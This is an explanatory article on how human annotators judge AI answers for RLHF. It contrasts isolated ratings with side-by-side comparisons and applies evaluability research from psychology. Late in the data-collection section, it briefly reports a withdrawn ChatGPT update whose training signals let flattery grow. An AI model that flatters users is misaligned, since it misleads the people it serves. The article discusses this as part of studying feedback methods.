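# Which response qualities human annotators can only judge side by side

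## Collecting human judgments of AI answers

A large language model first learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text. It can then answer a request in many ways, good and bad, and developers have to train it to give the good answers. They do much of this work by paying people, usually called annotators, to judge a model's answers. They use the judgments to train the model further, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to find out whether a new version is better than the old one.

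Annotators usually have to combine many qualities of an answer, such as its correctness, honesty, completeness, length and fluency, into a single verdict. The weight of a quality is how much a given difference in it changes that verdict. Weights can depend on whether the annotator sees one answer or two.

### From judgments to a training signal

OpenAI described its version of the process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update. After a model's basic training, the company fine-tunes it on example answers of the kind the company wants, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

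Such a run produces more answers than people could score, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a limited number of human judgments and use it to score the rest. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns one number. The researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF that the most common design is a language model with an extra final layer that outputs the score.

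A reward model can also be used to select answers without training the answering model any further. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had a model write several answers to each request and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n. Other methods skip the reward model and train the answering model directly on the judgments. All these methods depend on the annotators' judgments, so if annotators gave too little weight to completeness, the resulting answers will tend to be thin.

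### One request, two answers

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to get limescale out of a kettle. A plain answer might read: "Half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water. Boil it, leave it for an hour, pour it away and rinse. Then boil some fresh water and throw that away too, or your tea will taste of vinegar." A more polished one might read: "Limescale is a common problem in hard-water areas, but the good news is that it's easy to fix! Simply boil a mixture of white vinegar and water, let it work its magic, and rinse thoroughly for a kettle that looks as good as new." The polished answer leaves out the proportions, the soaking time and the second boil, though nothing in it is false.

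In isolated evaluation, the annotator sees the request, one of these answers and a scale. Bansal and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 and told annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgment. The polished answer is correct, friendly and well written, so an annotator who sees it alone may well give it a 6. Nothing on the screen mentions soaking for an hour, so the annotator has to think of it themselves.

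In side-by-side evaluation, the annotator sees the request and both answers. In a check reported in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, annotators saw the user's prompt and two anonymized answers, labelled Response A and Response B, and could choose A, B or a tie. Anyone who reads the two kettle answers this way can see that one lacks the soak and the second boil, though they may still prefer the friendlier tone. The evaluability hypothesis in psychology holds that comparison helps most with qualities that are hard to judge alone.

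A choice between answers also doesn't record why the person made it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A person asked who the South African president was. One model gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check the latest sources. It was more accurate, longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

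### The two training objectives

Write x for the request and y for an answer. When the judgments are ratings, the standard objective is regression, which means that the reward model should predict the number the annotator gave. Bansal and colleagues rescale each rating to a value a between 0 and 1 and minimize the average of

(σ(f(x, y)) − a)²

where f(x, y) is the reward model's raw score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the loss is the squared gap between the predicted rating and the actual one. If the polished kettle answer got a 6 and the plain one a 5, a linear rescaling gives targets of about 0.83 and 0.67, and training moves each score towards its target. No term in the formula sets one answer against the other.

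When the judgments are comparisons, developers mostly use a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, turns this probability into σ(r_i − r_j). Training then looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

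−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where y_c is the answer the annotator chose and y_r the one the annotator rejected. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability of the actual choice is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and the update to the model is correspondingly larger.

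The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. Because both answers respond to the same request, any part of the score that depends only on the request also cancels out. A reward model can therefore learn from one comparison that the plain kettle answer beats the polished one, but not whether either answer is good. Regression on annotators' ratings does fix a level, though that level is only as reliable as the ratings.

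The basic comparison loss doesn't account for ties. Bansal and colleagues discarded them, whereas Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a business-oriented language model, describes keeping some tied pairs with a target probability of 0.5. Developers can also record how strongly annotators prefer one answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators mark each preference as slight, ordinary or strong, and multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. They then trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same answers and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better answer. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, the basic Bradley-Terry loss 91.5 and the version weighted by strength 92.7. A model that started from the regression model and continued with weighted comparisons reached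 93.7. These results come from one dataset and one benchmark, but the small spread gives little reason to think that the important differences come from the formula itself.

Once trained, both kinds of reward model score one answer at a time. Comparisons affect a reward model only through its training labels.

### How many answers, and on which scale

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting this kind of data. That choice combines a decision about how many answers the annotator sees with one about the response scale, the form in which the annotator replies.

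*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes the "evaluation mode", meaning whether people see options together or singly, from the "evaluation scale", meaning the kind of answer they give. In one experiment it reviews, some participants picked the more acceptable of two settlements to a dispute while others rated settlements one at a time, so both mode and scale differed between the groups. In another, all participants named a salary for a job candidate, and the only difference was whether they saw one candidate or two. Any shift in the second experiment must therefore come from the mode, whereas a shift in the first could come from the mode, the scale or both.

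For AI answers the two decisions give four combinations.

| | Reply with a rating | Reply with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer shown** | Rate the polished kettle answer from 1 to 7 | Give the polished kettle answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down |
| **Two answers shown** | Read both kettle answers, then rate each from 1 to 5 | Read both kettle answers, then pick the better one or declare a tie |

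Annotators can see two answers together and still rate each one separately. This is the combination people most often overlook, and it can be hard to spot in descriptions of datasets. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that annotators rate responses individually when the data are meant for regression. But in their own data collection, annotators got a prompt and two responses, rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said which they preferred. Because annotators saw both responses when rating them, the RewardBench scores above compare only scales and formulas and don't show how rating responses in isolation affects the results.

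In the same data, the strength of the annotators' preference closely tracked the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. Yet when two answers had received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The five-point scale was too coarse to record differences that the annotators could see. This may explain some of the disagreement between isolated ratings and comparisons that Bansal and colleagues found on more than half of all pairs.

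The training objective need not match the response scale. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had scientists rate AI-written hypotheses, then converted each scientist's ratings of five hypotheses into pairs and trained on them with the Bradley-Terry model. Five ratings without ties yield ten pairs. Cohere also asked annotators to rate two answers and built preference pairs from the ratings that differed. A Bradley-Terry loss in a technical report therefore does not show that annotators compared answers. Pairs built from ratings may also be worse than direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues found them "comparatively lackluster" in early experiments, and suspected that people who rate answers individually approach the task with different expectations from people who rank them.

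### Degrees of isolation

It is hard to have people judge an option in complete isolation. Hsee and colleagues reserve the term "pure separate evaluation" for designs in which each person sees only one option. They note that when the same person judges several options at different times, the later judgments are partly comparative, because the person may recall the earlier options. They treat the distinction between separate and joint evaluation as a continuum.

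Paid annotators seldom judge an answer in isolation, since they may rate hundreds. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies that train audio models on preferences, repeats a common explanation for why annotators agree less on ratings than on rankings. According to this explanation, people rate each item relative to the ones they have already heard, not against a fixed standard. Two annotators who have heard different items would therefore apply different standards. The review counts absolute scores as a kind of comparison when the listener has another item at hand, and as independent labels otherwise.

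What an annotator remembers probably matters as much as how much they remember. Someone who has just rated fifty answers about taxes, recipes and football knows roughly how long and how fluent a chatbot's answer usually is. That doesn't help them with the kettle question, because no earlier answer mentioned soaking. If they saw the plain kettle answer ten minutes ago, they are close to making a side-by-side evaluation, though a remembered answer is harder to check against than the answer itself. A developer who wants to know how isolated the ratings were has to ask whether the same person saw several answers to the same request, and in what order.

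### What developers use now

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, calls the binary preference, a choice between two answers side by side, the most common form of feedback in RLHF. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings only as supplementary data. The largest recent public example is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains more than 40,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three to five people. Annotators chose among six options ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark a pair as having no valid answer.

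Commercial developers publish much less. *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, relays a Business Insider report that Anthropic was using about 1,000 software engineers to improve its programming tool Claude Code. The engineers compared code from two models, picked the output they preferred and judged whether it was as detailed as the prompt asked. They earned $280 for a task of about an hour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, mentions workers who help through "preference selection" and gives no further detail. Lambert's textbook notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that nobody outside the companies knows how they balance human labels against labels from AI judges.

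Judgments of single answers are now mainly thumbs up and thumbs down from users. OpenAI added that signal to the training of the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. It believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The episode is weak evidence against judging answers one at a time, because the update bundled several changes, the thumbs came from ordinary users rather than trained annotators, and the tests before release, whose measures included side-by-side preferences, had looked good too.

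Whoever decides whether annotators see one answer or two also decides, usually without knowing it, how much completeness, correctness, length and tone will count in what the model learns. Which of these qualities count for less when annotators see one answer, and which when they see two?

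## Why some qualities count for more when options are compared

In the 1990s, psychologists began to answer that question with experiments on shoppers and recruiters rather than annotators. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, used the word "evaluability" for how easily a person can tell whether a known value is good or bad without comparing it with another. He argued that when people can't tell, the quality has little effect on their judgment of a single option, but it counts for more once they have a second option to compare. Qualities that people can already judge alone gain much less from a comparison.

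### What people know before they judge

Hsee and colleagues describe a person who knows an option's value on some quality, cares about that quality and knows which direction is better, but finds it hard to judge whether the value is good or bad. Their example is a traveller who learns that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night. The traveller would rather pay less, but has no idea whether $50 is cheap or expensive in that country.

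Each of these assumptions can fail for AI answers. An annotator who overlooks a wrong date doesn't know how accurate the answer is, and a second answer will help only if it draws attention to the date. Someone who doesn't care whether an answer cites sources won't start to care because one of the two answers cites them. And for some qualities, neither more nor less is always better. Most readers prefer a longer answer only up to a point, so seeing which of two answers is longer doesn't settle which is better.

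The soaking step missing from the polished answer about the kettle is a borderline case. The annotator can see which steps the answer gives but may not know whether it leaves any out.

### From a value to a verdict

One admissions officer sees an applicant who scored 610 on the GMAT, a business school admission test, and another officer sees an applicant who scored 590. How differently they rate the two applicants depends on their reference information, which is what they know about the average, best and worst scores. Hsee and colleagues describe the relation between a quality's value and its judged goodness as a curve. The steeper the curve, the more weight the quality has in isolated evaluation.

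Without reference information, the curve is flat, because an officer who knows only that higher is better has no reason to place either 590 or 610 above or below the middle of the scale. Individual ratings may vary widely because people guess, but on average the two applicants receive similar ratings.

Knowing the average changes the shape of the curve. If the average is 600, a score of 610 looks good and 590 looks bad. If the average is 500, both look good and the officers barely distinguish them. In the simplest version, the curve is a step at the average. In practice, people assume that a score far above the average is better than one just above it, so the curve is S-shaped and steepest around the average.

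When people know the best and worst scores, the whole curve is steep, because every extra point visibly moves an applicant towards the top. The narrower the range, the steeper the curve, so twenty points count for more if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

When 610 and 590 appear side by side, an officer doesn't need any of this to see that 610 is better. The officer may even overestimate how much the difference matters, a tendency psychologists call distinction bias.

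Hsee and colleagues tested the three curves on 294 college students. Each student read that Jane, a foreign applicant to a university, had taken an "Academic Potential Exam" in her own country. All were told that the exam measured potential well and that higher scores were better. Each student saw one of four scores and rated Jane's potential to succeed from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). About a third of the students were told nothing about other people's scores, a third were told that the average was 1,250, and a third were told that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

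| Mean rating of Jane | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| **Average known** | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| **Range known** | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without information about the average or range, an extra 300 points raised the rating by only 0.71, and no two scores received significantly different ratings. When raters knew the average, the increase was 2.28, and three quarters of it came between 1,200 and 1,300, the scores on either side of the average. When they knew the range, the increase was 5.26, and the ratings for all the scores differed significantly from one another.

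The top row isn't quite flat, and Hsee and colleagues suspect that the students were guessing from their knowledge of other tests. With only about 25 students for each combination of score and information, the study could easily have missed a gentle slope. The bottom row also favors the hypothesis, because two of its four scores were the worst and best possible. But the two middle scores show the same pattern. Between 1,200 and 1,300, ratings rose by 0.34 with no information, 1.69 with the average and 2.54 with the range.

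People can ignore enormous differences for the same reason. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1992 survey in which separate groups said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The respondents presumably cared about birds and knew that saving more of them was better. But they did not know what counts as a large number of dead birds, and nobody showed them the other two figures.

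### Two qualities that pull in opposite directions

Options usually differ on several qualities, and the hypothesis predicts which option will gain from a comparison. In the experiment on salaries for job candidates, Hsee asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer for a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 on the university's five-point scale. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

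| Mean salary offered | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate shown alone** | $26,800 | $32,700 |
| **Candidates shown together** | $33,200 | $31,200 |

The students knew from daily life what a 4.9 meant, but had no standard for KY programs. Hsee checked this by asking those who had seen only one candidate how clear an idea they had of each figure. On a scale from 1 to 4, their answers averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. Seeing the candidates side by side raised the experienced candidate's salary by $6,400 and lowered the other's by $1,500, as one would expect if students who saw 70 programs in isolation hadn't realized that 70 was a lot.

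The shift between the two formats is statistically significant, but the side-by-side preference for the experienced candidate, taken on its own, falls short of the usual threshold (p = 0.1).

The hypothesis allows a preference reversal in only one direction. The option that is better on the hard quality must win side by side, and the option that is better on the easy quality must win in isolation. A reversal in the other direction would count against the hypothesis. It doesn't predict a reversal every time, because the hard quality must matter enough, or differ enough between the options, to outweigh the easy one. Comparison can therefore make a quality count for much more without changing which option wins, and anyone who looks only for reversals will miss such shifts.

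A quality can be easy to judge on its own without being a number. Hsee also had 116 students name a price for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and in like-new condition. Students who saw both offered more for the one with more entries, but students who saw only one offered somewhat more if it was the like-new one. Everybody knows that a torn cover is worse than an intact one, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have.

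### Switching the reversal off and on

Hsee chose qualities for these experiments that he expected to be hard or easy to judge, so some other difference between them might explain the results. A stronger test keeps the options the same and changes only how easily people can judge one of the qualities. Hsee did this with 202 students and two multi-disc CD players of the same brand and with the same warranty. One player held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students read that distortion measures sound quality and that less is better. They then said how much they would pay, knowing that such players cost between $150 and $300.

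In half of the conditions, students received no further information. In the other half, they also read one sentence, which gave the range of distortion for most players on the market as 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). By that standard, 0.003% is close to the best and 0.01% is poor.

| Mean price offered | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| **Range not given, shown alone** | $212 | $256 |
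| **Range not given, shown together** | $228 | $204 |
| **Range given, shown alone** | $222 | $177 |
| **Range given, shown together** | $222 | $186 |

Without the sentence about the range, students who saw only one player offered $44 more if it was the one with the larger capacity, while students who saw both offered $24 more for the one with the better sound. With the sentence, both groups offered more for the better-sounding player, by $45 when they saw one player and by $36 when they saw both. The sentence shifted the gap between the players by $89 for students who saw one player, but by only $12 for those who could already compare the two.

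Nearly all of the change came from the 20-disc player in isolation, whose price dropped by $79 because students could now see that its sound was poor. The price of the 5-disc player rose by $10. In a typical isolated rating, good reference information may therefore mainly help raters notice weak options that had passed as acceptable.

The students were asked whether they had any idea how good the distortion figure was. Their average answer rose from 1.98 to 2.53 on the four-point scale, still well below the 3.2 or so for disc capacity. They felt only slightly better able to judge the figure, but that was enough to change what they would pay.

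Hsee had already produced a reversal by the opposite route, making one of two hard-to-judge qualities easy to judge. He described two televisions to 98 students, one rated 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, the other 40 and 18. When both ratings were unexplained index numbers, students preferred the clearer set both side by side and in isolation, though its lead in isolation was not significant. When he explained that the warranty rating was the warranty's length in months, they still preferred the clearer set side by side, but in isolation they leaned towards the longer warranty (p = 0.12).

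These two experiments are the best evidence that evaluability itself is part of the reason some qualities count for more in comparisons. Students in the isolated condition judged only one CD player, but adding one sentence that gave the range brought their judgments into line with those of students who saw both. People may well also think harder when they compare options. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews research in which people took longer over side-by-side judgments and relied less on feeling and more on numbers. But this can't fully explain the CD player result, because the students who were told the range still had only one player to think about.

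In two experiments in *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026), people who knew a base rate responded more closely to the size of a number, but positive or negative wording biased them as much as it biased people who didn't know the base rate. Reference information can even make people give less weight to a quality they already understand, if it shows them a wide range. Hsee and colleagues suggest this may explain why, in an experiment by other researchers, telling shoppers that microwave ovens cost from $99 to $299 didn't bring their ratings into line with their choices. The $40 difference between the two ovens on offer may have looked small next to the $200 range.

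### When less looks better

People who judge two options separately can rate the worse one higher, even when the other is at least as good in every way that should matter. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 69 students how much they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces into a 10-ounce cup, and the other put 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup, which overflowed. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7.

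Few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. People who see only one serving therefore judge the amount against whatever reference comes with it, in this case its own cup. When they see two servings side by side, they compare the servings with each other instead and favor the larger amount.

Hsee found the same thing with dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had 40, made up of the same 24 plus six more intact cups, one more intact saucer and nine broken pieces. Among 104 students, those who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the small set and $23.25 for the large one, while those who saw both offered $29.70 and $32.03. In a third experiment, 83 students rated the generosity of a friend's gift without comparing it with another. A $45 scarf from a shop with scarves costing up to $50 seemed more generous than a $55 coat from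 a shop with coats costing up to $500 (5.63 against 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6).

These are small studies of students making imaginary purchases, so it matters whether the results replicate. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated all three with 403 participants and registered their plan in advance. They report effects in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Square brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

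| Effect | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| **Scarf seems more generous than coat, in isolation** | 0.70 [0.24, 1.15] | 0.99 [0.72, 1.26] |
| **Smaller ice cream preferred in isolation** | 0.74 [0.12, 1.35] | 0.32 [0.07, 0.56] |
| **Smaller dinner set preferred in isolation** | 0.97 [0.43, 1.50] | 0.76 [0.50, 1.02] |
| **Larger ice cream preferred side by side** | 0.92 [0.42, 1.40] | 0.33 [0.23, 0.43] |
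| **Larger dinner set preferred side by side** | 0.37 [0.02, 0.72] | 0.09 [−0.05, 0.23] |

The surprising half of the finding replicated, but the expected half was weaker. For dinnerware, the side-by-side preference for the larger set nearly disappeared. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a talk about the replication at the 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, suggests that the mechanism behind the effect may therefore lack support. If comparison lets people see that 31 intact pieces are more than 24, they should have been willing to pay clearly more for the larger set.

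Preferences may not have reversed because some people don't want a box with nine broken pieces in it, however many good ones it also contains. But the hypothesis requires only a change in weight, and the results shifted substantially in the predicted direction. The smaller dinner set had a clear advantage when judged alone and none when judged side by side.

The harder problem is that other mechanisms predict the same shift in judgment. Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* reports four studies in which people averaged the parts of a package when they judged it alone and added them up when they compared it with another. If so, broken saucers lower a set's average when it is judged alone, and intact cups add to its total when sets are compared, whether or not anyone finds the number of pieces hard to judge. The less-is-better effect is therefore good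 evidence that isolated and side-by-side judgments differ, but weaker evidence than the CD experiment about why they differ.

Research on charities gives better support for the side-by-side half. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) told participants how much each charity spent on administration and how many lives it saved for every $1,000 donated. In their second study, with 201 participants, two of the charities each spent 5% on administration, but one saved five lives and the other two. Participants who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $284 if it saved five lives and $316 if it saved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw both said they would give $358 to the charity that saved five lives and $60 to the other.

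Comparing charities side by side made people respond to the number of lives saved, but they still took account of administration costs, the figure they had relied on when judging a charity in isolation. When compared with the same charity that saved two lives, a charity that saved five received an average gift of $358 if it spent 5% on administration, $294 if it spent 30% and $241 if it spent 90%.

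*The Closing-the-Gap Effect* (Habib, Hardisty and colleagues, 2024) reports six preregistered experiments on whether people prefer to help a charity that is close to its fundraising goal or one that is far from it. In the first, 300 British participants decided what to do with a possible £100 lottery prize. Those who saw one charity gave £56 if it had raised a tenth of its goal and £51 if it had nearly reached its goal. Those who saw both gave £65 to the charity far from its goal and £35 to the other.

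Donations exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because people who see two charities have to split one sum between them. Annotators face the same kind of trade-off when they must choose one of two answers, but not when they rate both side by side.

### Mode, knowledge and the nature of the quality

By 2010 the hypothesis had grown into general evaluability theory, which covers any situation where people may or may not respond to differences in something they care about. According to Lu and Hsee's summary in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation* (2018), how easily someone can judge a quality depends on the evaluation mode (one option or several), what the person knows, and whether the quality is inherently easy to judge or people have to learn how to judge it.

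Knowledge here means reference information, such as the range of test scores, that the person already has or is given. The nature of the quality refers to whether people have a built-in standard for it. People can tell without being taught that a room is too cold, but they need an explanation to understand what a distortion of 0.01% means.

The effect of each factor depends on the others. A comparison helped students a great deal when they knew nothing about distortion, but very little once they knew its range. It would help even less with the temperature of a room, for which people have a natural standard. Comparison should therefore add the most weight to qualities that lack a natural standard, when the people judging them haven't learned one.

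No fixed list can separate hard qualities from easy ones, because the difficulty depends on what the rater knows. Hsee expected that people in the ice cream trade might value the 8-ounce serving more even in isolation, since they know what a given amount is worth. He didn't test this, but by the same reasoning, a plumber who has descaled many kettles would notice at once that the polished kettle answer leaves out the soak, while an office worker might not.

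How a quality is presented also matters. Caviola and colleagues found that donors judged administration costs more easily when they saw the costs as a ratio. The ratio has a known best and worst value, because a charity can't spend less than 0% or more than 100% of a donation on administration, whereas the number of lives saved per $1,000 has no fixed maximum.

### Qualities that people think should not count

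Most of the experiments on evaluability share a weakness, which is that the quality that was hard to judge was also the one people would more readily defend as a reason for their choice. A music student can easily justify paying more for a dictionary with more entries, but would feel a little foolish paying more for a clean cover. Similarly, the fullness of a cup is no reason to pay more once the amount of ice cream is known. Comparison may therefore make people stick to the reasons they approve of, rather than make any quality easier to judge.

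An early version of this objection concerned the experiment on settlements to a dispute between neighbours. When participants compared the two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated $500 each as more acceptable. Hsee and colleagues explain that people can't tell whether $600 is a good settlement but can tell at once that it is unequal. Max Bazerman, one of Hsee's co-authors, had proposed elsewhere that people want equal treatment but think they should go for a larger payoff, and that comparison favours what they think they should choose. Hsee and colleagues concede that this is an appealing alternative for the settlements, but object that in a case like the programmers, nobody can say in advance which of the two qualities people want and which they think they should choose.

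Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, treated the objection as a second factor, justifiability, which is whether people believe they should base their decision on a quality. They also note that a reversal between options that differ in two qualities doesn't show which quality's weight changed. The quality that is hard to judge alone may have gained weight when the options were compared side by side, the easy one may have lost weight, or both. They therefore varied one quality at a time.

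The difference between having written 100 programs and 200 is hard to judge but plainly relevant to a programming job, so it should have more influence when candidates are compared side by side. Whether a candidate belongs to a minority that faces discrimination is easy to see, but most people would say that it ought not to count. If it sways them anyway, it should have more influence when they judge one candidate alone, because there is no second candidate to make the unfairness obvious. Four experiments supported both predictions, especially the second, which nobody had tested before. One experiment took place in a natural setting, and another varied evaluability and justifiability independently.

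| | People think it should count | People think it should not count |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to judge alone** | More weight side by side | Unclear, because the two influences conflict |
| **Easy to judge alone** | Similar weight in both formats | Less weight side by side |

The predictions in the top left and bottom right cells come from Li and Hsee. The other two are what one would expect from combining the two influences.

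Neither evaluability nor justifiability can replace the other as an explanation. Telling students the range of distortion figures reversed their preference between CD players judged alone, and justifiability can't explain this because the range didn't make sound quality a better reason to buy one. Evaluability can't explain why a quality that everyone can judge alone still loses weight in a comparison. The charity experiments also suggest that a quality doesn't gain weight just because it's easy to compare. When Habib and colleagues replaced the charities with for-profit businesses, people who saw two of them no longer gave more to the one further from its goal. The gap was just as visible, but people didn't regard a company's shortfall as a reason to help it.

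For an AI answer, the two factors often predict the same thing. The soaking time in the kettle answer is easy to notice in a comparison and obviously relevant, so both factors predict that it will count for more side by side. They can differ on the polished answer's cheerful tone, which an annotator can judge at a glance. If only evaluability matters, the tone should have about as much weight side by side as in isolation. If annotators also believe that tone shouldn't decide a question about limescale, it should lose weight once they can see that the friendlier answer leaves out two steps. To find out which happens, a researcher would have to vary the tone while keeping the steps the same, collect judgments in both formats, and ask the annotators separately whether tone ought to count. The result matters in practice because reference information can help annotators who rate answers in isolation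 notice when an answer is incomplete, but it gives them no reason to stop rewarding a cheerful tone.

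## Predicting which answer qualities are underweighted in isolated ratings

The students who priced CD players knew the distortion figure, even if they couldn't tell whether it was good. Chatbot answers don't come with figures for qualities like accuracy or completeness, so annotators have to estimate each one before they can judge whether it is good. Either step can fail, and a second answer usually helps much more with the judgment than with the estimate.

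### Four questions about a quality

To predict how much weight a quality will gain when annotators see two answers instead of one, ask:

1. Can the annotator detect its value? Nobody marks an answer down for a wrong date they haven't noticed.
2. Does the annotator know what value is good? If so, a comparison adds little.
3. Is more always better? For length, it isn't.
4. Does a second answer reveal something that the first one hides? It may include a step that the first leaves out, or contradict one of its claims.

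Side-by-side comparison should increase a quality's weight the most if annotators can see the quality but can't grade it in isolation, and if more of it is always better. If they can grade it in isolation, its weight should hardly change. If they can't detect it, its weight should stay low in both formats unless the other answer exposes it. And if more of it isn't always better, annotators comparing two answers may give it too much weight.

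A developer can test whether annotators detect a quality by asking them to report its value instead of rating it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark whether an answer contained each of ten kinds of error. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers reached 0.94 on whether a model had refused a reasonable request, but only 0.64 on whether it had stated something false, even though they saw two answers at a time. Agreement is only a rough guide to detection, because several people can all miss the same error. Planting known errors and counting how many annotators find them measures detection more directly.

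One way to test grading is to ask people how clear an idea they have of what a good value would be, as in the experiment on programmers' salaries. As a rule of thumb, the attributes that people judge easily in isolation are often qualitative, while those that need a comparison are almost always quantitative, according to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. Hsee and colleagues add that people can usually judge a yes-or-no attribute alone, such as whether an accountant has a licence or a vase is broken, because they know the only other value it could have. Annotators can therefore probably judge a refusal in isolation, but completeness and depth are matters of amount and probably need a comparison.

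### Predictions for nine qualities

The table assumes a paid annotator with ordinary reading skills and no special knowledge of the topic. Every entry is a prediction based on the four questions, not a finding.

| Quality | Change in weight from isolated to side-by-side evaluation | Reason for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Prediction: large increase | Annotators see what an answer includes but often don't know what it should include. A fuller answer shows them. |
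| **Depth** | Prediction: increase | Annotators see how detailed an answer is, but not how detailed it could have been. Past some point, extra detail no longer helps the user. |
| **Length** | Prediction: increase, possibly too large | Anyone can see which answer is longer, but longer isn't always better. |
| **Fluency** | Prediction: little change | Most adults recognize clumsy prose without a comparison. |
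| **Tone** | Prediction: little change, or a decrease | Annotators can judge it at a glance. Those who think it shouldn't count may discount it once they see that the answers differ in content. |
| **Correctness** | Prediction: small increase, or a larger one if the answers contradict each other | A plausible false claim usually looks just as plausible next to another answer. |
| **Honesty about uncertainty** | Prediction: small change, direction unclear | Annotators see the hedging but not whether the facts warrant it. Next to a confident answer, an honest one may look weak. |
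| **Instruction-following** | Prediction: little change for explicit requirements, an increase for vague ones | A request for three bullet points sets its own standard. "Keep it simple" doesn't. |
| **Harmlessness** | Prediction: little change for obvious harm, an increase for matters of degree | Most people recognize bomb-making instructions. Few know how much warning an answer about painkillers needs. |

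The possible decrease for tone comes from justifiability, the second factor that Li and Hsee tested. But if someone asks for comfort after a bereavement, a warm tone is part of a good answer, and there is no reason to expect annotators to discount it.

Honesty and harmlessness are the hardest to predict because the people judging may not agree on which direction is better. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users talk to two models at once and pick the better response. They had GPT-4-Turbo rate the responses on most of 29 properties, then estimated how much each property affected users' choices. When the request was unsafe, harmlessness and admitting limits were among the three properties users favoured least, presumably because people who make such requests want them fulfilled. Annotators with written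 guidelines may choose differently, but a developer can't assume that side-by-side comparison will favour every quality it wants.

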